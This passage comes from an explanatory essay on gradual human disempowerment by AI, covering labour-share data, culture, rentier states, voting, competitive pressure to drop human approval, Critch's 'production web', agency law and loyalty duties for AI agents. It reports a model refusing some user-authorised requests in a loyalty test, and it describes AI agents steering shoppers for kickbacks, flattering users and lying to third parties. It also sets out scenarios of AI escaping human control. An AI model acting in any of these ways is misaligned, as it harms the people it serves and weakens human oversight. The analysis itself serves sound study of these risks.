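The ownership objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that humans as a whole must lose their income, but it offers most individuals much less reassurance. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarises a November 2026 speech on AI and inequality by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. The wealthiest tenth of American households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the bottom half held about 2%. The median household had $215,000 in wealth. At an assumed return of 5%, that would yield $10,750 a year, though part of the wealth is probably a home, which pays no cash income. If AI raised returns to 20%, the same household would get $43,000 a year, but many households own almost nothing to earn a return on. In a separate survey,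 31% of respondents lacked the cash for a $500 emergency.

Davidson accepts that the likely result is a strong concentration of economic power among humans. He suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a stake in the market, and let people spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year, though it would still depend on the state being willing to set up the scheme and protect it.

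### What the income data show

If AI were already replacing labour on a large scale, workers' share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and the country is on track for its first year below half since records began in 1929. This share can fall without Americans earning less, because other income, especially corporate profit, is growing considerably faster than pay.

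A second official series, the labour share, stood at 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It isn't directly comparable with the 49.6% figure for employee pay because, for example, it includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. The gap between the two figures is therefore not a fall from one quarter to the next, which would show up only within a single series.

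*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that the labour share was 63.9% in early 2000. According to EconoTimes, Barr said that the share began to fall in 2001, fell faster after the pandemic and dropped particularly steeply over the past year. Today's AI therefore can't have caused most of the decline. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of it, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Barr named three explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

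The steep drop in the past year coincides with the spread of AI agents, but this is weak evidence that they caused it. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers by AI so far, and even some evidence of AI adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI may be replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors. Profits can rise during an AI boom for reasons unrelated to replacing workers, such as heavy spending on chips and data centres.

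Workers as a group have lost part of their share of American output to owners, but they have not become poorer. When their share falls from 63.9% to 52.8%, output has to grow by 21% for their total income to stay level. American output has grown by much more than that since 2000, even per person.

Some workers own shares through their pensions, so part of the growing profit reaches them. These figures also don't measure influence, since someone with a falling share of national income can still vote, sue and change jobs. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to find out whether companies and governments take less notice of people whose work AI has replaced.

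### Culture

Culture, in this argument, covers beliefs, customs and ideologies as well as books and films. People influence it deliberately through what they choose to read, make and pass on. It has also depended on people because ideas could spread only through human minds, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. Culture has therefore had to keep people alive and productive, but that limit would no longer apply if AI did the work. Davidson, who is critical of much of the paper, thinks this is a great point.

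AI systems can write most of what people read, and they can read and repeat what other AI systems write. An idea could then spread widely without doing its human audience any good. People pick up many of their opinions from friends, and someone who talks mainly to an AI companion may pick them up from a product instead. Existing incentives could make this worse. A platform that earns money from attention already gains from videos that people regret watching, and AI could make such videos more compelling.

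Davidson replies that people can still control the demand for culture after losing control of its supply, because producers have to make what people want as long as people have most of the money. He also expects a natural correction, in which people harmed by addictive content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit replies that this argument treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. If AI shapes what people want, their demand is no longer an independent check on what AI supplies. Cultural influence also doesn't follow money closely. Kulveit points to anonymous accounts on X, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that often influence right-wing debate in the United States and even the views of billionaires.

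Davidson notes that humans would still own the AI systems that produce culture. But one of Kulveit's co-authors asks why people already produce clickbait. The owners might be shareholders in companies that compete for attention, and each company would lose business if it held back from such content.

Another commenter compares AI-made culture with the French Enlightenment. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, though his ideas threatened it, because witty writers were scarce and few of them were on the king's side. AI could make wit abundant. If people who wanted to keep humans in charge paid for just 1% of AI-generated content, that 1% might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose the message they preferred. This is a good reply to the fear that AI would drown out pro-human ideas by volume alone, but it assumes that people would see the 1%, which depends on how platforms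 rank it.

There is little evidence that a whole culture could come to work against the people in it. X's algorithmic feed shifted users' political views in a large experiment, and trained models can be very persuasive. These results support the much weaker claim that software can change what people want.

### The state

Governments depend on people for money, staff and force. Citizens pay taxes on their wages and run the ministries, where an official can delay an unlawful instruction or tell a journalist about it. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of these constraints on governments. A state could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, process benefit claims with AI agents, and use automated surveillance and weapons against protesters.

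Explicit control would weaken less visibly. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend which laws to pass, draft them, and even explain existing law. They would still vote on each bill, much as the recruiter still chooses whom to interview, but most of the thinking would have happened before they saw it. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow or as a security risk.

A state that taxes AI and pays every citizen an allowance would prevent poverty, but it would no longer depend on its citizens for revenue. The payments would continue only as long as politicians had some other reason to make them.

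### Lessons from oil states

Some governments already depend little on taxing work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government's income comes largely from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that the governments of three such states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, have lost the incentive to look after their people. It treats them as a warning and concludes that countries should pass a token tax, a form of robot tax, before their own governments lose that incentive.

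The paper also claims that most citizens of these countries live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil revenue has paid for public-sector jobs, subsidies and free health care. Their citizens are fairly well off but have little say in government, because both countries are monarchies in which the ruler holds most of the power. A government can share its wealth with people it doesn't need, perhaps to keep them quiet, while giving them little power. These two countries are better examples of relative than absolute disempowerment.

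Norway, the obvious counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work if they exist before the money arrives. But Norway also taxes wages heavily and needs its people to run the country, so its example doesn't show what would happen if the government stopped depending on them.

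The analogy with oil states is limited because oil pays for a government but can't do its work. Every oil state still needs officials, soldiers, engineers and cleaners. If AI could do their work too, governments would depend on people less than Saudi Arabia's ever has, and there is no historical example of that. Several oil-rich monarchies were also monarchies before oil drilling began, so it is hard to separate the effect of oil from what came before it.

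The Gulf states also complicate the idea of implicit alignment. Their economies rely heavily on foreign workers, more than on many of their own citizens, yet the states treat these workers worse than citizens, giving them far fewer rights and no vote. Legal status and political ties can matter more than economic usefulness, which is somewhat reassuring for people who keep their citizenship after AI takes their jobs.

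### Voting without economic leverage

*How to Count AIs* argues that citizens of a democracy could protect themselves politically, because they will still have the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A government that lets its citizens go hungry can expect to lose the next election, even if it doesn't need them as workers. Voters are already using this power. Reuters reports that the American midterm elections of November 2026 swung partly on a backlash against the rapid build-out of AI.

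Kulveit doubts that formal power will keep bringing real power, and cites the British monarchy as an example. The king still appoints the prime minister and signs every law, but others make the decisions. Voters could lose real power in the same way, with elections still held on schedule but changing very little.

A commenter on Davidson's essay objects that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I went to war with Parliament and was executed. James II was overthrown, and his successor had to accept tighter limits. Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British kings gave up their remaining power with these examples in mind. If AI systems took power from people in the same way, they would take some countries by force and the rest would surrender, which sounds more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual loss of power. The monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power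 behind it, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without a fight.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why a government might lose its incentive to listen to voters, but their argument is weak here because elections are meant to provide that incentive whether or not voters are useful. For voting to fail, something else must also go wrong. Leaders might rig elections once they no longer need human soldiers and officials to cooperate, or AI might shape opinion so thoroughly that voters approve of whatever happens. Both are possible, and easier to imagine in countries where elections are already unfair.

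### AI that is loyal to its owner

Another objection is that AI could replace people's work and still act for them. Davidson thinks many of the problems with overseeing an AI-run state could be fixed if everyone had an AI system that actively represented their political interests. Such a system could read a long bill and explain to a voter how it would affect her. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful advisers, and would learn that they were going to lose power while they could still prevent it. He adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control over what happens.

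Defenders of the hypothesis deny that loyal AI would be enough to keep people in control. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the loss of human control the baseline outcome even if developers align AI with its users, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an August 2025 interview that people would lose control even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

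Much depends on whom the AI is loyal to. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than any person in it. If the US government's systems were loyal to the state as a whole, officials might end up approving decisions that none of them had real power to change. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't notice the first problem and change the systems' goals. He also asks why AI loyal to the state would neglect one of the state's formal goals, protecting its people.

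One of Kulveit's co-authors expects a large "alignment tax", meaning that safer AI would perform noticeably worse than less safe AI. Companies and armies could then know how to build loyal systems but still choose less safe ones because their rivals did. The co-author also imagines leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI takes over afterwards. Davidson replies that this scenario involves misaligned AI, since an owner with a loyal system wouldn't need to accept such a bargain.

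Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He agrees that the danger would go away if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A retailer's sales agent can be aligned in Kulveit's weaker sense and still fail the shopper, and an economy full of such agents could serve only the agents' owners.

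Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He spent a couple of days on the work and describes his notes as very rough.

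He also tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more persuasive than he expected. In that scenario, around 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies gradually stop selling the truthful kind. The companies come to believe their own marketing, and even their leaders lose access to honest advice. The first step is plausible, given the approval-trained chatbots described earlier. The later steps are harder to believe, because a company's own staff would have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for themselves.

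The paper is vague about how the most powerful people would lose control. Davidson could not see concretely how the heads of the largest states and AI companies would lose power. In a related criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that several gradual scenarios, including this one, improve on purely technological accounts by bringing in politics and economics, but say too little about how those domains work.

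The vagueness matters less for everyone else. Most people own little capital and hold no office, so it takes fewer steps to argue that they could lose their economic leverage while a small elite kept its own. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. The loss would be permanent only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules, and that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment.

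## Would people notice the loss of control and stop it?

People often reverse bad decisions. Companies drop products that lose money, and voters remove governments they dislike. Anyone who expects a permanent loss of influence has to explain why people wouldn't reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might notice it, but doubt that they could coordinate to stop it. They argue that whoever acted first would lose out to competitors, and that companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

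### The competitive trap

Suppose two retailers use AI agents to buy stock from suppliers, and staff at both approve every deal. Approval takes a day, so a retailer that drops it gets the best offers first. The table gives one retailer's yearly profit in millions of pounds, with invented figures:

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 5 | 1 |
| Drop approval | 8 | 3 |

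Each retailer earns more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it and earn £3 million each, although they would earn £5 million each if both kept it. If only one restored approval, its earnings would fall to £1 million. A rule requiring both to keep approval would let them earn £5 million each, but if it applied in only one country, it would leave them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

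Kulveit and colleagues describe two further pressures. Employers must pay minimum wages, social security contributions and the cost of safety rules for human staff, but few such costs for AI. And people who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to train for it, so a retailer that later wants to hire human buyers may struggle to find any.

The trap works only if agents are so good that human checks cost more than they save. If an unsupervised agent's mistakes cost a retailer £4 million a year, the retailer earns more by keeping human approval, whatever its rival does. When the rival also keeps approval, the retailer earns £5 million by keeping it and £4 million by dropping it. When the rival drops approval, the retailer earns £1 million by keeping it and loses £1 million by dropping it. In that case, competition pushes companies to keep people in charge.

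### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical future in which this pressure goes much further. Software that advises managers becomes good enough to do their jobs. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, because those deals are faster. With robotic factories, they eventually need nothing from companies outside the group, which Critch calls the production web. They sell people plentiful goods at very low prices, but they also use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans can no longer survive.

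Several groups have a chance to intervene along the way:

| What happens | Who could stop it | Why they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Software takes over management | Managers and owners | Companies that automate less fall behind |
| Software and robots replace the other staff | Workers | They leave with generous retirement packages |
| Automated companies trade too fast for human banks | Banks and regulators | In one version, digital currencies leave auditors little to examine. In another, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules lose business to others |
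| The companies' purposes become unclear | Company boards | They can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content |
| Goods become abundant and cheap | Courts | The law looks for harm to consumers, who seem better off |
| People realise that the companies' aims conflict with their own | Governments | A shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them |

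In one version of Critch's story, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. Both versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. For example, when a group walks to a restaurant, the person in front may change, and anyone who wanders off tends to catch up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. Likewise, shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web, because other companies would take over its business.

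Some of these failures are more plausible than others. Managers already hand decisions to software. But the courts fail in Critch's scenario because he considers only competition law, which in the United States focuses on consumer welfare. A company that drained a city's drinking water would break environmental law even if its goods were cheap. Governments could also bar companies from trading unless auditors can read their accounts.

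One commenter points out that the essay assumes companies always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against automation. Critch's faster version of the story partly answers this objection, because the customers have little to complain about. Automated organisations build free houses on a huge scale, give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation, and place favourable stories in the news.

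The story also depends on misaligned AI. The companies are supposed to maximise production, but their real objectives are whatever their training happened to produce, and these conflict with human survival. The competitive trap by itself explains why companies would remove people from decisions, but not why the resulting companies would destroy farmland that their human owners need.

### Why other institutions might not step in

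People expect different parts of society to correct one another, as when governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and journalists expose both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these parts can also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that save money by replacing staff could similarly pay for lobbying against rules that require human approval, and for advertising that makes such rules look old-fashioned. Weaker rules would then let them replace more staff and save more money.

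Even successful remedies can move the problem elsewhere. A state allowance, for example, would replace lost wages but make people dependent on the government. To protect people from manipulative AI content, officials would need the power to decide what counts as manipulative, and they could use that power against their critics. Giving voters more control over the state would limit that danger but also increase the rewards for using AI to sway them.

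This shows that a remedy can backfire, but not that it always will. Helpful influence can also travel along these connections, as in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Groups friendly to the industry spent $27.9 million of this. Their backers included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that wanted more safety rules or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million.

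Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Leading the Future, the AI industry's main network, lost the only competitive race it entered, which was in South Carolina, while the safety groups did well. Wealthy people in the industry tried to turn economic power into political power, as the hypothesis predicts, but their opponents spent more. One election can't show whether their opponents will keep outspending them, especially if AI companies become much richer.

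### Small harms that add up to a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society that keeps running but no longer needs people, while the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines one that breaks down. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, caused suddenly by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

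Her main example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for a basic income. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

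The important change in this scenario is that society loses its ability to correct itself. After a blackout, a healthy society repairs the grid and often improves it. Kasirzadeh argues that as damage accumulates, a new disruption becomes more likely to reinforce existing problems than to prompt repairs. For example, the electricity company needs working banks, and the banks need electricity.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region to the whole world. But vaccines also spread through those connections, though unequally, so they can help societies recover too. The scenario is a thought experiment rather than a forecast. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how to set the threshold beyond which harms become critical, and without that threshold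 it is hard to tell whether a society is moving towards collapse or away from it.

### What "irreversible" would require

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way to restore it. Each step needs its own evidence. Studies of hiring tools or chatbots can support the first step and perhaps part of the second, but they provide almost no evidence for the third.

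The loss of control would be permanent only if people lost the power to change the arrangement, the alternatives to it, or the institutions that could manage the change. A retailer with a bad AI purchasing agent can return to human buyers as long as somebody still knows how to do the job. A country whose food deliveries depended entirely on AI might keep the legal right to switch it off but be unable to do so without people going hungry. Over several years, it might still regain control by rebuilding a delivery system that people could run.

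High costs can preserve an arrangement for a very long time without making change impossible. In 1846, the British Parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing one track width, and today's trains still run on it. A permanent loss of influence would have to survive every later attempt to undo it, including attempts by people willing to pay a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put any real pressure on the government.

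### The missing resistance

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that this whole class of scenarios leaves out much of what makes societies change course. It focuses on the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. Jedlička finds that both include positive feedback, which amplifies a change, as when lobbying leads to weaker rules and then to more lobbying. He finds no negative feedback, which dampens a change, as a thermostat does. In his reading, people in these scenarios look on while society slides towards catastrophe.

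Jedlička argues that they overlook, among other things, how people interpret events. People act on what they believe is happening, so a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction that people will lose control to AI could instead prevent that outcome, if enough people believe it and react. Jedlička calls a sufficiently powerful reaction a "social singularity". It would redirect the development, use or regulation of AI, possibly before the feared technology had arrived.

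Organised conflict is missing too. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over studios' use of AI. Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one political bloc and people who lose work or autonomy to form another. The second bloc may be better organised than the Luddites, because many workers whose jobs are at risk today are skilled professionals.

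People can also react to the same product in opposite ways. Some will become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI restricts their freedom and push back. Countries will differ too. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "global and permanent", but Jedlička doubts that the United States, the European Union and China would all follow one path to it, because their laws and institutions are so different. A country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible, though it would face the competitive trap if its rivals grew faster.

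Both accounts mention resistance. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating harm includes partial recoveries, although the overall trend is towards greater fragility. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance, but this makes matters worse because governments respond by watching them more closely. This largely supports Jedlička's criticism. Kulveit and colleagues give a real reason why resistance might fail, which is that AI could suppress protest, but it applies only once a state has a security system that can do this. In the years before that, workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

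However, resistance can fail, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the power loom. Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had only short-lived effects, that a defeated uprising can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt. He lists ways in which history might branch but does not work out what conditions would lead to each. The screenwriters won some limits on the use of AI while studios still needed them, so success depends largely on whether people resist before they lose that kind of bargaining power.

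### Opposition in 2026

Many Americans are already worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a public opinion research centre. In the poll, 64% of respondents, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which means many people who want the government to act doubt that it will do so competently.

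People who worry about AI don't always vote on that basis. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a poll let voters choose any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, because a voter can care a lot about AI and still care more about prices. Hashim concludes that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

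Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres across ten states, and 40 of them went against the industry. Hashim reports that the day after the election, the bank Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. Technology shares fell because investors feared slower construction, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

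This is the negative feedback that Jedlička found missing. The spread of AI provoked a reaction that could slow it down, without a revolt. But the warning from Goldman Sachs was a forecast, and companies may build their data centres elsewhere. Banning a data centre also gives a shopper no say over what a retailer's agent tries to sell her. Hashim expects Congress to pass strong AI legislation in early 2027, though it would need the president's signature. Irwin and colleagues note that the victorious Democrats agree on little about AI and may split.

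Meanwhile, people kept adopting agents. Meta's Muse more than doubled its daily users between early October and the end of November. Those users may not be the people who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast, but a person can hold that view and still find an agent useful, much as a retailer can join the race to automate while disliking it.

### Companies that changed their minds

There is little clear evidence that public opposition has made companies withdraw or restrict AI agents. The clearest example of users forcing a change is still OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, but users were objecting to the chatbot's manner, not to a decision to replace people. Companies have reversed decisions to automate work, mostly because the technology performed worse than they expected.

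Ford is the best-known case. The carmaker had relied increasingly on automated quality checks, which are simpler than AI agents. According to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026), Ford vice president Charles Poon said in June 2026 that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product if given Ford's design requirements. Illingworth writes that Ford put 350 experienced engineers back on quality that month. But according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 engineers over three years, and not all of them were former employees. Ford's chief executive credited the change with reducing warranty and recall costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

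The payments company Klarna has rehired staff after AI fell short of expectations, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies, about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

A survey by SHL, which makes recruitment tests, suggests that such reversals are very common. SmarterArticles reports that 16% of the 2,036 employed adults surveyed in the United States and Britain said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them to return. That figure is hard to reconcile with the "relatively little displacement" that a governor of the Federal Reserve described in November, so some respondents may have counted a change of duties as a replacement. Among those asked back, 51%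 wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% written guarantees of job security, and 40% full information about how AI would be used in their role.

A company that cut jobs for AI can bring people back without giving them any more influence than they had before. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI. It expects employers to reverse half of those cuts quietly, using workers abroad or paying lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*).

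Ford's reversal fits the version of the trap in which mistakes cost a company more than it saves by cutting supervision. Faulty cars are expensive, so competition pushed Ford to bring people back. This correction works as long as people do something better than the machine, so it would weaken as AI improved. It also doesn't protect customers from an agent that makes money by steering them, because the company then has no costly failure to correct.

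### Why governments might react too late

Voters can easily notice a data centre near their homes, but a gradual change in who makes decisions gives them much less to react to. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) defines "policy myopia" as the tendency to deal with visible crises before less visible structural risks. In the paper's scenario, set around 2049, governments rely on AI far more capable than today's. The paper describes three ways policy myopia could lead to a lasting loss of control.

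AI systems that choose information to hold people's attention would make dramatic problems seem more urgent than slow ones. Each crisis would then draw money and experts away from prevention. Governments would hand more decisions to AI because human deliberation looked slow, and officials would lose the ability to question the results. Once expertise fell below some level, rebuilding it would cost more than any institution was willing to spend. The systems would also keep applying the values they were designed with, even after the public's values had changed.

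In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. If people can challenge AI decisions and high-impact problems are guaranteed attention, this still happens, but after 25 to 35 years. These figures come from the paper's equations and are not a forecast based on data from real governments. Sahoo also assumes that each crisis weakens institutions, but real institutions sometimes learn from a crisis. After the 2008 financial crash, for example, regulators introduced regular tests of whether banks could survive another one.

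Still, the bank tests came only after an obvious crash. A slow transfer of decisions to AI agents might never cause one, particularly if prices fell and services improved. The opposition of 2026 partly fits this concern. Voters blocked buildings they could see, while the agents that companies use to sell, advise and set prices met much less resistance.

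## What could keep agents loyal and people in charge?

Voters can block a data centre, but they don't vote on what a retailer's agent tries to sell, so limits on the agent have to come from courts, lawmakers, or the companies that build and use it. Many proposals start with agency law, the long-established rules for people who act on someone else's behalf.

### What a human agent owes

In American law, a person becomes an agent by agreeing to act for someone else, the principal, under that person's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the agent's duties. Under the duty of loyalty, she must put the principal's interests ahead of her own in everything connected with the job. She must also work carefully and competently, stay within her authority, pass on what she learns and keep the principal's money separate from hers.

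Loyalty matters because instructions are always incomplete. Suppose an employer asks an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by the next morning, without saying how. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150 over one that charges $100. The legal test is whether she could reasonably believe that her employer would agree, and given the urgency she probably could. But she may not choose the more expensive courier in order to earn a commission from it.

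AI agents fill the same gaps without any such duty. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $450. The agent pays $350 at one shop because the agent's maker has a deal with that shop, although another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent has followed its instructions, but the user is $50 worse off. Desai and Riedl point out that developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that these aims don't settle such conflicts of interest. They want developers to add loyalty and disclosure of whether the agent is acting for the user.

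Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on developers and deployers, since software has no money to pay damages. These companies would have four obligations:

- Disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent's choices.
- Prevent the agent from steering users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
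- Use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

A lawyer who trades shares using a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would apply the same principle to a company that studies data on its users' purchases for its own benefit. They doubt that disclosure is enough, because a shopper can't see the options her agent passed over. The eBook experiment supports their doubt, since "Sponsored" labels and a warning did little to make the chatbot less persuasive.

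The Open Markets Institute also wants AI agents that do the work of human agents to have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to put someone else's interests first. It argues that if policymakers won't require this, they must at least make sure users understand when an agent works for a corporation. It also wants ordinary users to have data protections like those that business customers of AI agents already get.

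A little evidence suggests that models can follow such duties. *Loyal Agent Evals* tested 47 scenarios in which the instructions spelled out what the agent owed its user. The model almost always asked for confirmation and avoided kickbacks when the scenario called for it, but it also refused some requests that the user had authorised. The test shows that a model can behave loyally when instructed to, but a deployer that earns commissions has little reason to write such instructions without a legal duty.

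Companies may object that loyalty is too hard to define for systems they don't fully understand. Owens and Law (2026) reply in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that such difficulty would be a reason not to deploy the agents. Their reply goes too far if it means that companies must guarantee loyalty, since no firm can guarantee the loyalty of its human advisers either. But a company can refuse commissions and test its agent's recommendations without fully understanding the model.

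### Loyal to whom?

A duty of loyalty to the shopper suits an agent she sends out to find a washing machine, but not the agent in the retailer's chat window, which acts for the retailer. A human salesman owes customers honesty, but they don't expect him to recommend a rival's shop. The proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues applies only when an agent acts on a user's behalf with authority she has delegated, so it wouldn't cover most conversations with a sales agent.

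Many products fall between these two. Owens and Law cite Walmart's chief executive as saying that customers who used Sparky, the company's AI assistant, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. People planning a large shop may be more likely to use an assistant, so the figure doesn't prove that Sparky steered customers into spending more. It does show why Walmart would want customers to use Sparky, whether or not those customers think it works for them.

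Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside the user's. *AI Agents are not ready* notes that each layer of control can build in preferences that conflict with the user's. It describes this layered control as one of the features agency law was developed to govern, but finds the comparison with human agents harder to sustain for AI.

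In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes that courts decide case by case whether a company that deploys an AI system owes its users loyalty. They would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. A retailer that offers "your personal laundry adviser" might then owe more than one that offers a "sales assistant". Within the role it had taken on, the company could not accept kickbacks or exploit a user's emotional reliance, and it could not use its terms of service to avoid these duties. This would particularly help users of companion apps, whose losses are often not financial.

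Marks believes that American courts can start now, without new legislation. Genasci Smith and colleagues think a statute is necessary because they doubt that the common law covers these companies. Their view has some historical support. More than a decade ago, legal scholars proposed that digital platforms should owe their users similar duties, but the idea never took hold in law. Marks replies that platforms had no defined purpose and did not invite the kind of trust that an AI adviser does.

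Another approach is to give people agents that only they control. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts agents that platforms control with "agent advocates" that act for the user. But an independent agent needs access to shops, and shops can try to refuse it. Desai and Riedl cite a preliminary court order from March 2026 that barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon's site, where Perplexity had concealed that it was using an agent. This is one reason the Open Markets Institute wants competition and interoperability rules that would stop dominant companies from shutting out rival agents.

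Even perfect loyalty to each user wouldn't stop agents from interfering with one another, as they did in the simulated clinic. It also wouldn't protect third parties, since an agent loyal to its user might lie to everyone else.

### What European law already forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same requirement of significant harm.

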